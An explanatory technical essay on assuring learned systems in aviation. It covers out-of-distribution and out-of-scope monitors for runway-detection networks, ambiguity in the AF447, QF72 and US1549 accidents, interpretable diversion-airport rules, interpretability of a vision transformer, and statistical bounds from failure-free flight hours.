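A simple rule can check the geometry against the navigation sensors. At 3.2 miles the aircraft is outside the ODD, so nobody has guaranteed that the network will work there, though it may still find the runway perfectly. Other limits are harder to check. A rule cannot confirm that the runway has distinctive markings without examining the image, which is the network's job. Dario and colleagues also point out that engineers often choose learned software because they cannot fully specify the conditions.

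### Out of distribution: appearance and content

An input can meet every condition of the ODD and still be unlike the training data. Dario and colleagues used LARD, a collection of landing images with 12,212 synthetic images for training, of which 7,868 (about 64%) met the ODD's geometric limits. They removed the rest and set aside some of the remaining images for validation, which left 6,410 images of 22 runways. But the ODD covers any well-marked runway in the world on a clear day. To distinguish unfamiliar inputs inside the ODD from inputs outside it, the researchers use "out of distribution" only for the former, which is narrower than the usual meaning.

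Haze, low sun or a dirty lens changes how an image looks but not where the runway is, so the right answer stays the same. Researchers call this covariate shift. A semantic shift changes what the image contains, for example by adding a lorry parked on the runway when no training image had one. The network may then be unable to give the right answer. If its only category is "runway", it cannot report a lorry, however accurate it becomes. The distinction also applies to other sensors. Extra noise in an airspeed signal is a covariate shift, while a failure that makes two sensors drift together is a semantic shift.

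Developers can prepare for haze by adding it to existing images and keeping the old labels, but to prepare for the lorry, somebody has to think of it and decide what the software should do. Changes in content are also harder to detect, because a lorry a few pixels wide barely alters the image's overall brightness. The boundary between changes in appearance and changes in content is not sharp, though. Thick fog changes the appearance until it hides the runway, and by then the image is also outside the ODD.

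### Out of model scope

A model's scope is the set of inputs on which it is accurate enough. Retraining the model changes its scope, even if the ODD and the aircraft stay the same.

Whether an image is in scope also depends on what counts as accurate. Dario and colleagues compare the box that the network draws around the runway with the true box. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area the boxes cover, and require a result of at least 0.7, although most applications accept 0.5. Suppose both boxes are 100 pixels square and the network's is 25 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 75 × 100 pixels and together cover 125 × 100, which gives 0.6. The image is therefore in scope at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

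A model can succeed on an unfamiliar input because its output doesn't depend on the unfamiliar part. A layer that takes an image x as input computes φ(Wx + b), so changing the image by δ adds Wδ to the sum inside φ. If Wδ is zero, the output stays the same no matter how large δ is. A network trained on runways among green fields may therefore work in a red desert if its weights are insensitive to colour.

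A neural network can also make errors on images that look familiar to a person. Suppose one neuron takes in a million pixel values, each with a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001 (invented figures). If every pixel changes by 0.01 in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel and the neuron's total shifts by about 0.01. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the total shifts by 10, a thousand times as much, though a person might not notice either change. Attackers can construct such images, and Dario and colleagues list them as a known source of errors on familiar-looking inputs. Errors also occur without an attacker, because training reduces the average error but can leave the network handling particular combinations of light and shadow badly, and engineers can rarely find out why.

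A run-time monitor can only estimate a model's scope in flight, because determining it exactly would require already knowing the right answer.

### Four runway images

The four invented images below all meet the ODD, so an ODD monitor, which checks the operating conditions, should accept them all. In Dario and colleagues' scheme, an OOD monitor examines only the input and should reject unfamiliar images. An OMS monitor examines the network's internal values or its output and should reject wrong answers.

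| Image | Network's answer | OOD monitor should | OMS monitor should |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Familiar: a runway among fields at midday | Correct | Accept | Accept |
| B. Familiar: a similar runway, with an ordinary shadow along one edge | Wrong: the box includes the shadow | Accept | Reject |
| C. Unfamiliar: a desert runway in orange evening light | Correct | Reject | Accept |
| D. Unfamiliar: a runway beside a solar farm with long dark panels | Wrong: the box surrounds the panels | Reject | Reject |

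The designers must decide what to do when the monitors disagree. If one rejection is enough, the aircraft discards the answers for B, C and D. That stops both wrong answers but also loses the correct one for C. Dario and colleagues measured this kind of loss and found it too frequent for safety-critical use. If it takes two rejections, the aircraft keeps the correct answer for C but also accepts the wrong one for B.

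Image D would also pass an OOD monitor that measured only brightness and colour, because its novelty is in its content. If fog covered any of the four runways, an ODD monitor with access to weather data should reject the image before the network processes it.

### Ambiguous situations

A situation is ambiguous if the indications fit two or more states of the aircraft that require different actions. Let S(I) be the set of states that fit the indications I, and let a(s) be the right action in state s. The situation is ambiguous if S(I) contains two states s₁ and s₂ with a(s₁) ≠ a(s₂).

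Suppose an aircraft approaches two identical parallel runways and the network has to choose the one the controller assigned. The image does not show which one that is, so more training images would not help, and the best possible network would give each runway a 50% chance. The controller's instruction would resolve the ambiguity. Dario and colleagues' ODD avoids the problem by allowing only one runway in position for landing.

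Uncertainty about the state is harmless if every possible state calls for the same action. A crew that doesn't know which of two fuel gauges has failed can land at the nearest suitable airport either way.

None of the three flights below involved a learned system. The flight computers ran rules that engineers had written, and the crews used conventional checklists. But investigators established in detail what information was available at each moment, so we can ask how a learned system would have needed to use it.

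### Air France 447: conflicting signs of a stall

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of oncoming air. France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, reconstructed what followed in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode that no longer prevented a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet while losing speed. It stalled and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

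A continuous stall warning started 46 seconds after the disconnection. It stopped 54 seconds later, although the stall had worsened. The software treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots, a rule meant to prevent false warnings. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. At least twice he apparently responded by raising the nose, which stopped the warning. If he was judging his actions by the warning, lowering the nose would have seemed to make things worse, even though it was the correct action.

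Other cues suggested that the aircraft was flying too fast. The airflow was noisy, an arrow on the speed display indicated acceleration, and a message gave a maximum speed but no minimum. The pilot may also have mistaken the shaking caused by the stall for an effect of high speed. At times the flight director, a display that guides the pilot's steering, indicated that the nose should go up. BEA concluded that the pilot mixed opposing responses, reducing thrust and raising the nose as if the aircraft were too fast, and applying full thrust as if it were stalling.

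The situation was ambiguous to the crew, but the aircraft had enough data to resolve it. At the last recorded moment, it was descending at 10,912 feet per minute, or about 108 knots, with a ground speed of 107 knots. Ignoring wind, its path was about 45 degrees below the horizontal while its nose was 16 degrees above, so the air was meeting it at about 60 degrees. These figures hardly depend on the pitot probes. By then it was far too late to recover, but the angle had already passed 40 degrees when the captain returned to the cockpit, about a minute and a half after the disconnection.

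A machine-learning adviser would have had to combine these measurements and treat the silent stall warning as missing data rather than as evidence that the aircraft was not stalled. It would also have had to act early. The crew did not need to know which airspeed reading was wrong, because the procedure for unreliable airspeed relied on setting suitable pitch and thrust. The flight computers had detected the inconsistent speeds but displayed no message about them to the pilots.

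Such an adviser might have learned to ignore stall warnings if it had been trained to imitate past crews. In earlier losses of airspeed that BEA studied, crews never applied the emergency manoeuvre, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. BEA described blocked probes as "known but misunderstood" in aviation, but the copilots had never met the fault at high altitude, with a long series of messages that their simulator exercise had not included.

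### Qantas 72: false data marked as valid

On 7 October 2008, another A330 was flying at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending intermittent false values. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found that the unit had probably labelled values of one quantity as another, and had sent the results as valid data.

ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes how the flight computers compared angle-of-attack readings from all three units and normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If either of these differed too much from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well for a single false spike, but not for several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The computers twice pushed the nose down. The first command lasted less than two seconds and threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119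 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously.

Each false value had a normal label and was marked as valid, so it passed those checks. However, the timing of the spikes was abnormal, and so was their disagreement with the two healthy units. A reading can therefore be in distribution on its own but out of distribution when considered with the last ten seconds of readings from all three units. A learned controller would have needed that longer history, and would have had to stop relying on the first unit even when its next reading looked normal.

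Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* reports that the faulty unit also set off false stall and overspeed warnings. If the pilots had believed either one, they might have made a correction the aircraft did not need.

This was the only known case of the design flaw causing a pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The ATSB considered that rate acceptable under the certification rules for a "hazardous" failure, one grade below catastrophic. The fault in the air data unit had occurred once before, in 2006, without upsetting the aircraft. A developer with all the fleet's earlier data would therefore have had no example of the accident to train on and would have needed to inject invented faults in simulation.

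The algorithm used written rules, but peer review, a safety assessment and simulation in the early 1990s still missed its flaw. Once investigators found the flaw, Airbus could redesign the algorithm. If the controller had been a learned one, engineers would have had to retrain it, then check that the new weights had not introduced errors elsewhere.

### US Airways 1549: a known emergency at the wrong altitude

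On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 flew into a flock of birds soon after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. According to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the aircraft reached only about 3,060 feet. The first officer began a three-part checklist for dual engine failure, but both pilots realised they were below the best speed for a restart and too low to reach it by diving. They landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

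The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the crew had no checklist for losing both engines at low altitude. The captain nevertheless started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that generates electricity. This preserved the flight-control mode that protects against a stall. NTSB (2010) recommended that manufacturers write such a checklist.

One comparison with the altimeter would have shown that the aircraft was outside the checklist's assumptions, but deciding what to do next was harder. A learned adviser that only reported being outside its ODD would have been correct but of little use. To help, it would have had to identify which steps still applied, such as starting the auxiliary power unit, and which there was no longer time for. An adviser that could only rank airports could not have suggested the river, which the NTSB concluded offered the best chance of survival.

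It was also ambiguous whether the engines could restart. Attempting a restart might save the aircraft, but if the birds had damaged the engines too badly, the attempt would use time the crew needed to prepare to ditch. The NTSB noted that no commercially available engine could identify the type of damage for the pilots. A learned system with the same sensors might have estimated the chance of a restart, but it could not have established what the damage was. The captain turned on the ignition in case the engines could restart, while the crew prepared to land without power.

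### What reliable reasoning should mean

Software reasons reliably in these situations if it chooses a correct action, chooses it again when the situation is repeated, reports confidence that matches its accuracy, and identifies what it cannot determine. Engineers can test all four by observing the software's behaviour, without settling whether it reasons as a person does.

A correct action is the best one available on the information at the time, and it has to come soon enough to use. The outcome alone is a poor guide. NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) credits the crew's decisions for the survival of those aboard, but also the good fortune that the aircraft carried equipment for long flights over water, which the rules did not require. In an ambiguous situation, the best action a is the one that minimises

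Σ p(s) × harm(a, s)

where p(s) is the probability of each state that fits the indications. Suppose a crew thinks excessive speed is more likely than a stall, by 70% to 30%. Lowering the nose does 10 units of harm if the speed is already too high and none in a stall, while raising it does 100 units in a stall and none at high speed. The expected harm is 7 for lowering the nose and 30 for raising it, so the crew should lower it even though a stall is less likely. The numbers are invented, but BEA describes a similar difference in risk. On modern airliners, drag rises so steeply at high speed that the aircraft is very unlikely to exceed the speeds its makers have tested.

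A network with fixed weights gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, so testers learn little about its consistency by replaying an input. They should also vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two warning messages or the noise in a sensor. Some software, including most language models as people normally use them, can give different outputs even for identical input. If it is right 90% of the time, it has only about a 35% chance of being right ten times in a row, assuming each attempt is independent. Consistent output can still be wrong, since a flight computer with fixed rules can repeat the same mistake every time.

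An AI system is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. An overall figure can hide failures in rare situations. For example, a system could give 1,000 answers with 99% confidence, 990 about ordinary flights and 10 about novel emergencies. If it got 99% of the first group right and all of the second group wrong, it would still be right 98% of the time overall. Testers therefore need to measure calibration separately for unfamiliar and ambiguous cases, and include enough of them for a meaningful result.

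A crew cannot learn what information is missing from a confidence score alone, even a well-calibrated one. A confidence of 50% could mean that the image is unfamiliar or that two runways fit it equally well, and asking the controller would solve the problem only in the second case. On Air France 447, useful software would have reported that the airspeed was unknown but that the aircraft had definitely stalled. On US Airways 1549, it would have left open whether the engines could restart. Software could avoid overlooking any uncertainty by declaring everything unknown, so testers must also count how often it declines to answer when it has enough information.

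## How a model's reasons can be read

A learned system can pass its tests for the wrong reason. For example, a runway detector might rely on the surrounding grass, and could then fail at a desert airport. To find such a flaw before it causes a failure in flight, engineers have to examine the model as well as its answers.

Designers can choose a model made of rules that a person can read, or they can train a neural network and then work out what its internal numbers represent. Readable rules suit inputs that already mean something to people, such as fuel and crosswind, but are of little use for camera images, where each input is the brightness of one pixel.

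### Choosing a diversion airport by rules

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) is developing an adviser for airline crews that will, among other tasks, recommend an airport when a flight can't continue to its destination. Djartov, Papenfuß and Wies tried a learning classifier system for this task in *Wings of Wisdom*. The model consists of IF–THEN rules that a training procedure produces from examples.

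The examples came from an online survey in late 2022 for pilots qualified on the Airbus A320. The 46 participants each ranked three airports in up to twelve scenarios. Each scenario included 21 numbers, seven for each airport: the distance from the original destination, the expected landing performance on the runway surface, the spare runway length, the crosswind, the tailwind, the fuel left on arrival and the number of runways.

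Each rule has a condition, an airport that it recommends, and a formula that predicts how good the recommendation would be. The software reaches a decision in three steps:

1. It compares the 21 numbers with the condition of every rule and keeps the rules that match.
2. For each airport a, it averages the predictions pᵢ of the matching rules that recommend a, weighting each by the rule's fitness Fᵢ, which is higher for rules that were accurate in training: P(a) = Σ Fᵢpᵢ ÷ Σ Fᵢ.
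3. It recommends the airport with the highest P(a).

Suppose two matching rules recommend airport A. One predicts a value of 80 and has a fitness of 0.9, and the other predicts 50 and has a fitness of 0.1. P(A) is then 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77. If the only matching rule for airport B predicts 70, the software recommends A. An engineer can list the three rules and see which one determined the recommendation.

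Training starts with no rules. When too few rules match an example, the software creates new ones centred on it. It then corrects the predictions of the rules that recommended the chosen airport and raises the fitness of those with small errors. Occasionally it copies two fit rules, swaps some values between the copies, changes others at random, and deletes weak rules to make room. Djartov and colleagues got their best results with 163 rules and 1,000 scenarios, but the model chose the right airport only 55–60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

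### Rules against a neural network

Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov (2026), in *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions*, expanded the same survey into 7,140 scenarios and compared a small neural network with two kinds of rule. A box rule sets a lower and an upper limit for each input and matches when

lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every input i

The paper does not print any of the rules its system learned, but part of one might read: "IF airport 1 has a crosswind of 0–12 knots and 600–1,500 metres of spare runway, and airport 2 has a crosswind of 15–30 knots, THEN choose airport 1." The full rule could have 21 such ranges.

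An ellipsoid rule matches when the scenario x is close enough to a central example μ:

(x − μ)ᵀ A⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ 1

The table of numbers A sets the size, shape and tilt of the region around μ. Tilt lets a rule express a trade-off that a single box cannot, such as accepting more crosswind when there is more spare runway.

The table gives each model's accuracy, first overall and then according to which of the three listed airports was the right answer.

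| Model | Overall | First airport | Second airport | Third airport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid rules | 86.3% | 86.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% |
| Neural network | 82.2% | 85.7% | 81.7% | 80.8% |
| Box rules | 78.3% | 83.6% | 82.7% | 75.8% |

The ellipsoid rules were more accurate than the neural network, which is evidence against the view that rules must be less accurate. The box rules were the least accurate of the three models, but a person can read them. The ellipsoids are much harder to read, as Quintero Guzman and colleagues acknowledge. With 21 inputs, a box needs 42 numbers, while an ellipsoid needs 252, of which 21 give its centre and 231 its shape. A system with 163 ellipsoid rules, as in the earlier study, would contain about 41,000 numbers before counting the prediction formulas, compared with about 14,000 in the neural network. An engineer could still see which rules had matched,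 but could not easily say why.

The box rules were about eight percentage points less accurate when the correct airport was listed third, although an airport's position in the list should not affect the recommendation. Engineers could look for the cause by presenting the same three airports in every order and comparing which rules match.

The accuracy figures are also weaker evidence about emergencies than they seem, because no pilot judged the new scenarios. The researchers matched each one to the most similar of the original twelve and scored each airport using the pilots' rankings in that original scenario, giving more weight to airports with similar characteristics. They treated the highest-scoring airport as the right answer, so the 86.3% figure measures agreement with their formula. The formula may also have favoured the ellipsoid rules, because both depend on distance from known examples.

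The original scenarios contained 36 airports, and there are 7,140 ways to choose three airports from 36. The scenarios therefore seem to cover every possible combination. Each airport would then appear in 595 scenarios, and a random split would put about 400 of those in the training set. The test would measure how well a model handles new combinations of familiar airports, which is much easier than handling an unfamiliar airport.

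Even the survey answers do not always identify one right airport. In two of the twelve scenarios, the pilots' favourite was only slightly ahead of the runner-up. The survey also described an aircraft with no faults and gave no reason for the diversion. Djartov (2025) points out in the doctoral thesis *Interpretable AI-Enhanced Multi-Criteria Decision-Making for Time-Critical Emergency Applications* that pilots would judge the same airports differently after an engine failure or with a seriously ill passenger. None of the 21 inputs covers these situations, so the rules and the network could not take them into account. Djartov's later simulated scenarios include technical problems, and the models rank all the airports instead of picking one.

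Quintero Guzman and colleagues also used a method that works on any model, readable or not. They shuffled the values of one input across scenarios and measured how much worse the model performed. Landing performance was among the most influential inputs, which makes sense for a choice of runway. But the method does not show whether better landing performance makes a runway more or less likely to be chosen, so a model that tended to choose slippery runways could produce the same result. An engineer would have to read the rules or test further to learn the direction of the effect.

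### Heat maps

A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. A rule that specified a range for each number would be explicit, but nobody could learn anything from reading it. Engineers therefore tend to use neural networks for images and generate explanations afterwards, often as heat maps that colour each pixel by its estimated contribution to the output.

One way to make a heat map is to cover parts of the image and record how the output changes. Another uses gradients, which measure how fast the output f changes as a pixel changes. A gradient can miss an important pixel. Suppose the output rises with a pixel's brightness until the brightness reaches 1 and then stays level. At a brightness of 2, the gradient is zero, although the pixel's brightness is the reason the output is high. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients along a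 straight path from a neutral image x′ to the real image x:

contribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In the example, with a neutral brightness of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. The contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full change in the output. The contributions of all the pixels in an image always add up to f(x) − f(x′).

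This exact total can make a heat map look more reliable than it is. The result depends on the neutral image. If that image is black, every black pixel gets a contribution of zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, even if the network relies on the dark tarmac. Djartov also cites research in which gradient-based maps did not respond to changes in the model's weights and looked much like the output of a simple edge detector. A runway has strong edges, so such a map would outline it whatever the network had learned. An engineer can check for this by replacing the weights with random numbers. If the map barely changes, it doesn't describe what the network learned.

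Runway detection is difficult to explain because the network gives a location as well as a label. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) notes that an explanation of an object detector has to cover both. Even a correct heat map shows only which pixels mattered, not whether the network responded to the painted stripes there, their contrast with the tarmac, or the colour of the haze in front of them.

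### Locating the corners of a runway

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a network's internal values represent and how they produce its output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) used it to try to identify what a network responds to. They say that a full account of a modern network is out of reach. They propose instead that, at minimum, the network must separate the content of an image from its visual style and base its output mostly on the content.

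The network locates the four corners of a runway in a camera image. Other software can then calculate the camera's position from the corners and the runway's known dimensions. This calculation is sensitive to small errors. If a runway 5 kilometres away is 10 pixels wide in the image, but the corners the network locates imply a width of 11 pixels, the aircraft seems about 450 metres closer than it is.

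The images come from LARDv2, a public collection that Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) describe in *LARD 2.0*. It contains about 110,000 computer-generated images of runways at 260 major airports, seen in clear weather from 280 metres to 6 kilometres away. The researchers rendered views from the same aircraft positions with Google Earth Studio, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and two flight simulators, X-Plane and Flight Simulator. An error of a few metres in a runway corner would have spoiled the labels, so they measured the runway ends separately in each source. They split the airports about evenly between the training and test sets, so that a model could not succeed by memorising a location.

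Valentin and colleagues used every source except Flight Simulator. They cropped each image around the runway, assuming an earlier stage had already found it. About 64% of the images came from airports with parallel runways, so the researchers marked the intended runway by painting a small block in the top left corner of the image, red for the left runway, blue for the right and green for the centre.

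The network is a vision transformer, so it divides the 224 by 224 pixel image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide, and repeatedly combines information between them. For each patch p, it produces an embedding zₚ, a list of 384 numbers that represents the patch in its surroundings.

To locate corner k, the last layer multiplies each embedding by a learned list of weights wₖ, which gives the patch a score wₖ·zₚ. A formula called soft-argmax turns the scores into proportions α that add up to 1, and then averages the patch centres cₚ in those proportions:

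αₚₖ = exp(wₖ·zₚ) ÷ Σ_q exp(wₖ·z_q)

corner k = Σₚ αₚₖ cₚ

For example, if three patches in a row have centres 7, 21 and 35 pixels from the left edge and scores of 0, 2 and 1, their proportions are about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, which put the corner 23.2 pixels from the edge. The answer can therefore fall between patch centres. The last layer has only 4 × 384 = 1,536 weights, too few to do much of the computation, so most of the information about the corners must already be in the embeddings.

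The median error on the test images was 1.9 pixels and the mean was 4.4. Valentin and colleagues attribute the difference to a minority of images in which the runway is hidden or partly out of frame. They consider the median acceptable, but say that errors above two pixels can put the estimated position out by hundreds of metres. Since the median is just below two pixels, almost half the images may have had errors above that level.

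### Splitting an embedding into directions

An individual number in an embedding rarely has a clear meaning. Researchers have found it more useful to look for directions, which are particular combinations of the 384 numbers. One direction might correspond to a runway edge and another to haze. If so, an embedding would be a sum of a few directions in different strengths:

z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂

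Here each d is a direction, each x is its strength, and nearly all the strengths are zero. If an embedding had only two numbers, (3, 4) would be a mixture of the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). With (0.6, 0.8) as a third direction, the same embedding is five times that direction alone. This is why Valentin and colleagues allow 512 directions for embeddings of 384 numbers.

The researchers do not choose the directions. They use a dictionary-learning method called K-SVD, which looks for the set of directions D and strengths X that reproduces the collected embeddings Z most closely:

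minimise ‖Z − DX‖², with at most 8 non-zero strengths per embedding

The method alternates between two steps. With the directions fixed, it finds the one that best matches an embedding, subtracts that part, and repeats this on the remainder until it has used eight directions. It then adjusts the directions to reduce the remaining error and starts again. Most patches show only background, so the researchers fitted the directions to the four patches that mattered most to the corner estimates in each of 47,472 test images, plus a summary embedding for each image. The eight directions accounted for more than 90% of the variation in these embeddings, so they summarize the embeddings well, but each direction may still have more than one meaning.

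### Sorting content from style

Valentin and colleagues classified a direction as content if it was active about equally often in all four image sources, and as style if it was concentrated in one or two. To measure this, they calculated the proportion of patches in each source where the direction's strength was not zero. They then divided the standard deviation of the four proportions by their mean to get the coefficient of variation (CV).

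A direction active in 10%, 9%, 11% and 10% of patches has a CV of about 0.07, while one active in 37%, 1%, 1% and 1% has the same average but a CV of about 1.6. The researchers placed the dividing line at the median CV, so half the directions would be classed as content even if the network had learned only style.

The researchers then looked at the patches where selected directions were strongest. Content directions matched threshold markings, tarmac edges and the horizon, while style directions matched textures and rendering faults. This supports the classification, but they showed only eight directions and described the selection as slightly curated. A stronger check would be to have people sort a random sample of directions without seeing the labels.

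Stability across sources is a better test of content when the sources differ more. Bougacha and colleagues found that runway detectors trained on ArcGIS or Bing images, both of which drape flat satellite photographs over the terrain, behaved alike and worked fairly well on each other's images. A detector trained only on X-Plane worked well on X-Plane images but poorly on the others. Google Earth Studio also uses satellite photographs but adds three-dimensional buildings. The four sources may therefore provide only two or three distinct styles. A direction that responded equally to the three satellite-based sources and not at all to X-Plane would have a CV of 0.58, which might be low enough for the direction to count as content.

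Features that all the sources share are a more serious problem. Valentin and colleagues give the example of clear skies, since directions that respond to them would count as content. Grass beside the runway also appears in every source, because it exists at the real airport, so a network that relied on it would still pass the test. The test can reveal whether a network relies on how a particular program draws a scene. To find out whether it relies on the surroundings instead of the runway, engineers would have to vary the surroundings while keeping the runway the same.

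The test can also reject useful features. If threshold stripes are sharper in one source than in the others, a direction that responds to fine stripes could be more active there and count as style. "Content" here therefore means features common to these four sources, and researchers must separately determine which of them the task requires.

### Which directions the output uses

A patch's score is the sum of contributions from its active directions. Suppose the middle patch in the soft-argmax example has a runway-edge direction with a strength of 5 and a haze direction with a strength of 2. With output weights of 0.36 and 0.1, the edge contributes 1.8 to the patch's score of 2 and the haze 0.2.

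Valentin and colleagues summarised this over all patches and all four corners with a reliance score for each direction j:

scoreⱼ = ‖W dⱼ‖ × average |xⱼ|

W contains the output weights for the four corners, so ‖W dⱼ‖ measures how strongly those outputs respond to the direction dⱼ. The average |xⱼ| measures how often and how strongly the direction is active. Over five training runs, content directions averaged 82% of the total score, with a spread of about five percentage points. The abstract's "almost all" of the weight is an overstatement, since nearly a fifth is on style.

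The score also does not establish what causes the output. Soft-argmax depends only on differences between patches, so a direction that adds the same amount to every patch has no effect. If the haze in the example adds 0.2 to every score, removing it leaves the corner at 23.2 pixels, while removing the edge from the middle patch moves the corner to 25.9. Yet if the edge were active in only one patch in twenty, its reliance score would be 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09, and the haze's would be 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The formula would then assign 69% of the reliance to the haze, even though the haze does not affect the corner's position. In other cases, the same flaw could exaggerate the share of content.

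The 82% also lacks a proper baseline. Content directions make up half the total, but they could get more than half the score by chance. Directions that are active in many kinds of image may have both a low CV and a high average strength, which would raise the content share whatever the output weights were. Repeating the calculation with random output weights would test this.

Style could also affect the answer before the last layer. For example, haze might weaken the runway-edge direction itself, and the output weights would not show this. To establish cause, researchers would have to remove or change a direction inside the network and measure how far the corners move. Valentin and colleagues leave such experiments for future work.

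A comparison of two networks suggests that the content share is a poor guide to accuracy. The main network started with weights from training on a large general image collection, and the second started with random weights. The median error was 1.9 pixels for the main network and 3.2 for the second, but their content shares, 82% and 80%, were statistically indistinguishable.

### The OOMS monitor

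The same directions can also be used to check the network in flight. Valentin and colleagues' out-of-model-scope (OOMS) monitor tests whether the internal features the network relies on are present, and rejects the output if they are not. They propose it in response to guidance in which EASA asks for monitoring of a system's "situation representation" as well as its inputs and outputs. The objectives they cite are in the human-factors part of that guidance, so EASA may have meant something broader than the embeddings of one vision network.

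An ODD check can't replace a check of this kind, because a network can fail inside its ODD and work outside it. Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector only on runways seen from aircraft positions and attitudes within the ODD, and it still found 4,632 of 8,178 runways seen from just outside it.

The monitor works on one summary of the whole image. It averages the patch embeddings in the proportions αₚₖ that located each corner, then averages the results for the four corners. It expresses this summary in terms of at most eight of the 512 directions and records aⱼ = 1 for each direction present and 0 for the rest. The probability that the image is in scope is then

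p = σ(b + Σ βⱼaⱼ)

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers required b to be zero or less and every β to be zero or more. An image with none of the chosen features therefore gets a probability of at most 50%, and each feature present can only raise it. If b is −2 and three features with weights of 1.5, 1 and 1 are present, p is σ(1.5), or 82%. With only the first present, it is σ(−0.5), or 38%. An engineer can see exactly which missing features caused the rejection.

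During fitting, a penalty on large weights reduced most of them to zero. At the reported setting, the monitor used an average of 34 of the 512 directions. Of those, 78% were content directions, compared with the 50% expected by chance, and the other 22%, seven or eight directions, were style directions. Because every weight is positive, the presence of these style directions made the monitor more confident, so an image could pass partly because its rendering style was familiar.

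For the test, Valentin and colleagues took two kinds of crop from the LARDv2 test images. The in-scope crops contained the whole runway. The out-of-scope crops left all four runway corners outside the frame, so the network could not locate them. They fitted the monitor on 70% of the crops and tested it on the rest. Its AUROC was 0.96, meaning it gave a random in-scope crop a higher score than a random out-of-scope crop 96% of the time.

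This is a good result for such a small and readable monitor, but the task was artificial. Real failures are often less obvious than a missing runway. For example, the network might find the runway but place one corner on a shadow. Most of the expected features could still be present, so the monitor might accept the answer. Engineers normally need to know whether the output is accurate enough. This is the broader question of model scope, and the test did not measure it. The researchers already have a minority of images with large corner errors. They could check how many of these the monitor rejects, and how many accurate answers it also rejects.

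An AUROC doesn't give those two rates at any particular threshold, and a monitor on an aircraft would need a specific threshold. Suppose a designer chose one that rejected 90% of bad images and 5% of good ones (invented figures). At ten images per second, and if errors were independent, the monitor would reject a good image about once every two seconds. A landing system might compensate by using neighbouring images, but it could not tolerate accepting one bad image in ten if the same fault persisted throughout the approach.

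### What real flight images would add

None of the LARDv2 images came from a camera on an aircraft. Images taken in flight can be affected by glare, vibration, and raindrops or dirt on the lens, and real runways have worn paint and rubber marks that a rendering may not reproduce. Any of these could weaken a direction the network relies on or activate one it should ignore. The 512 directions might also describe real images poorly, which would give the monitor a bad summary of them.

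Researchers could begin to test this with existing data. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original version of the collection, which includes real landing footage with hand-labelled runways. Researchers could run Valentin and colleagues' network, directions and monitor on that footage without retraining. They could then measure the corner errors, check whether the content directions are active as often as before, and see whether the monitor's scores fall as the errors grow. If the errors grew and the scores stayed high, the monitor would be accepting outputs that could put the aircraft's estimated position hundreds of metres from its true position.

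## What can be shown before flight about untested inputs

Even a test on real landing footage would miss almost every image that a runway network will receive in service. Engineers have three ways to draw conclusions about untested inputs from the ones they have checked. They can run the system for many hours without a failure and calculate how high its failure rate could still be. They can measure its errors on a sample of data and use a theorem to bound its average error on new data from the same source. Or they can prove that it behaves correctly for every input in a defined region.

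Test hours and sampled errors support conclusions about average performance, so the system can fail on a rare kind of input without contradicting those conclusions. A proof covers every input in a region, but only if someone can define that region.

### Failure-free hours

The three billion clean hours behind aviation's billion-hour target are one case of a general rule. If a system fails with a small probability p in each flight hour, independently of the other hours, its chance of completing n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). Engineers who have seen no failures can rule out every p that would have made this chance less than 5%:

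e^(−pn) < 0.05, or pn > ln 20 ≈ 3, or p > 3/n

The failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, which means that a system with a higher failure rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time.

A record of 3,000 hours without a failure therefore puts an upper bound of one per thousand hours on the failure rate. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to collect three billion hours. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, or nearly 1,600 years.

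The method is more practical for less critical functions. For a "major" failure, the grade usually associated with assurance level C, the conventional limit is one per 100,000 hours. Showing that a system meets this limit takes 300,000 hours without such a failure, which 100 airliners could fly in a year.

The number of separate approaches is a better value for n than the number of images. A landing camera that takes ten images per second produces 36,000 in an hour, but these are not independent tests. Images from one approach show the same runway in the same weather, so a network that misreads one will often misread the next.

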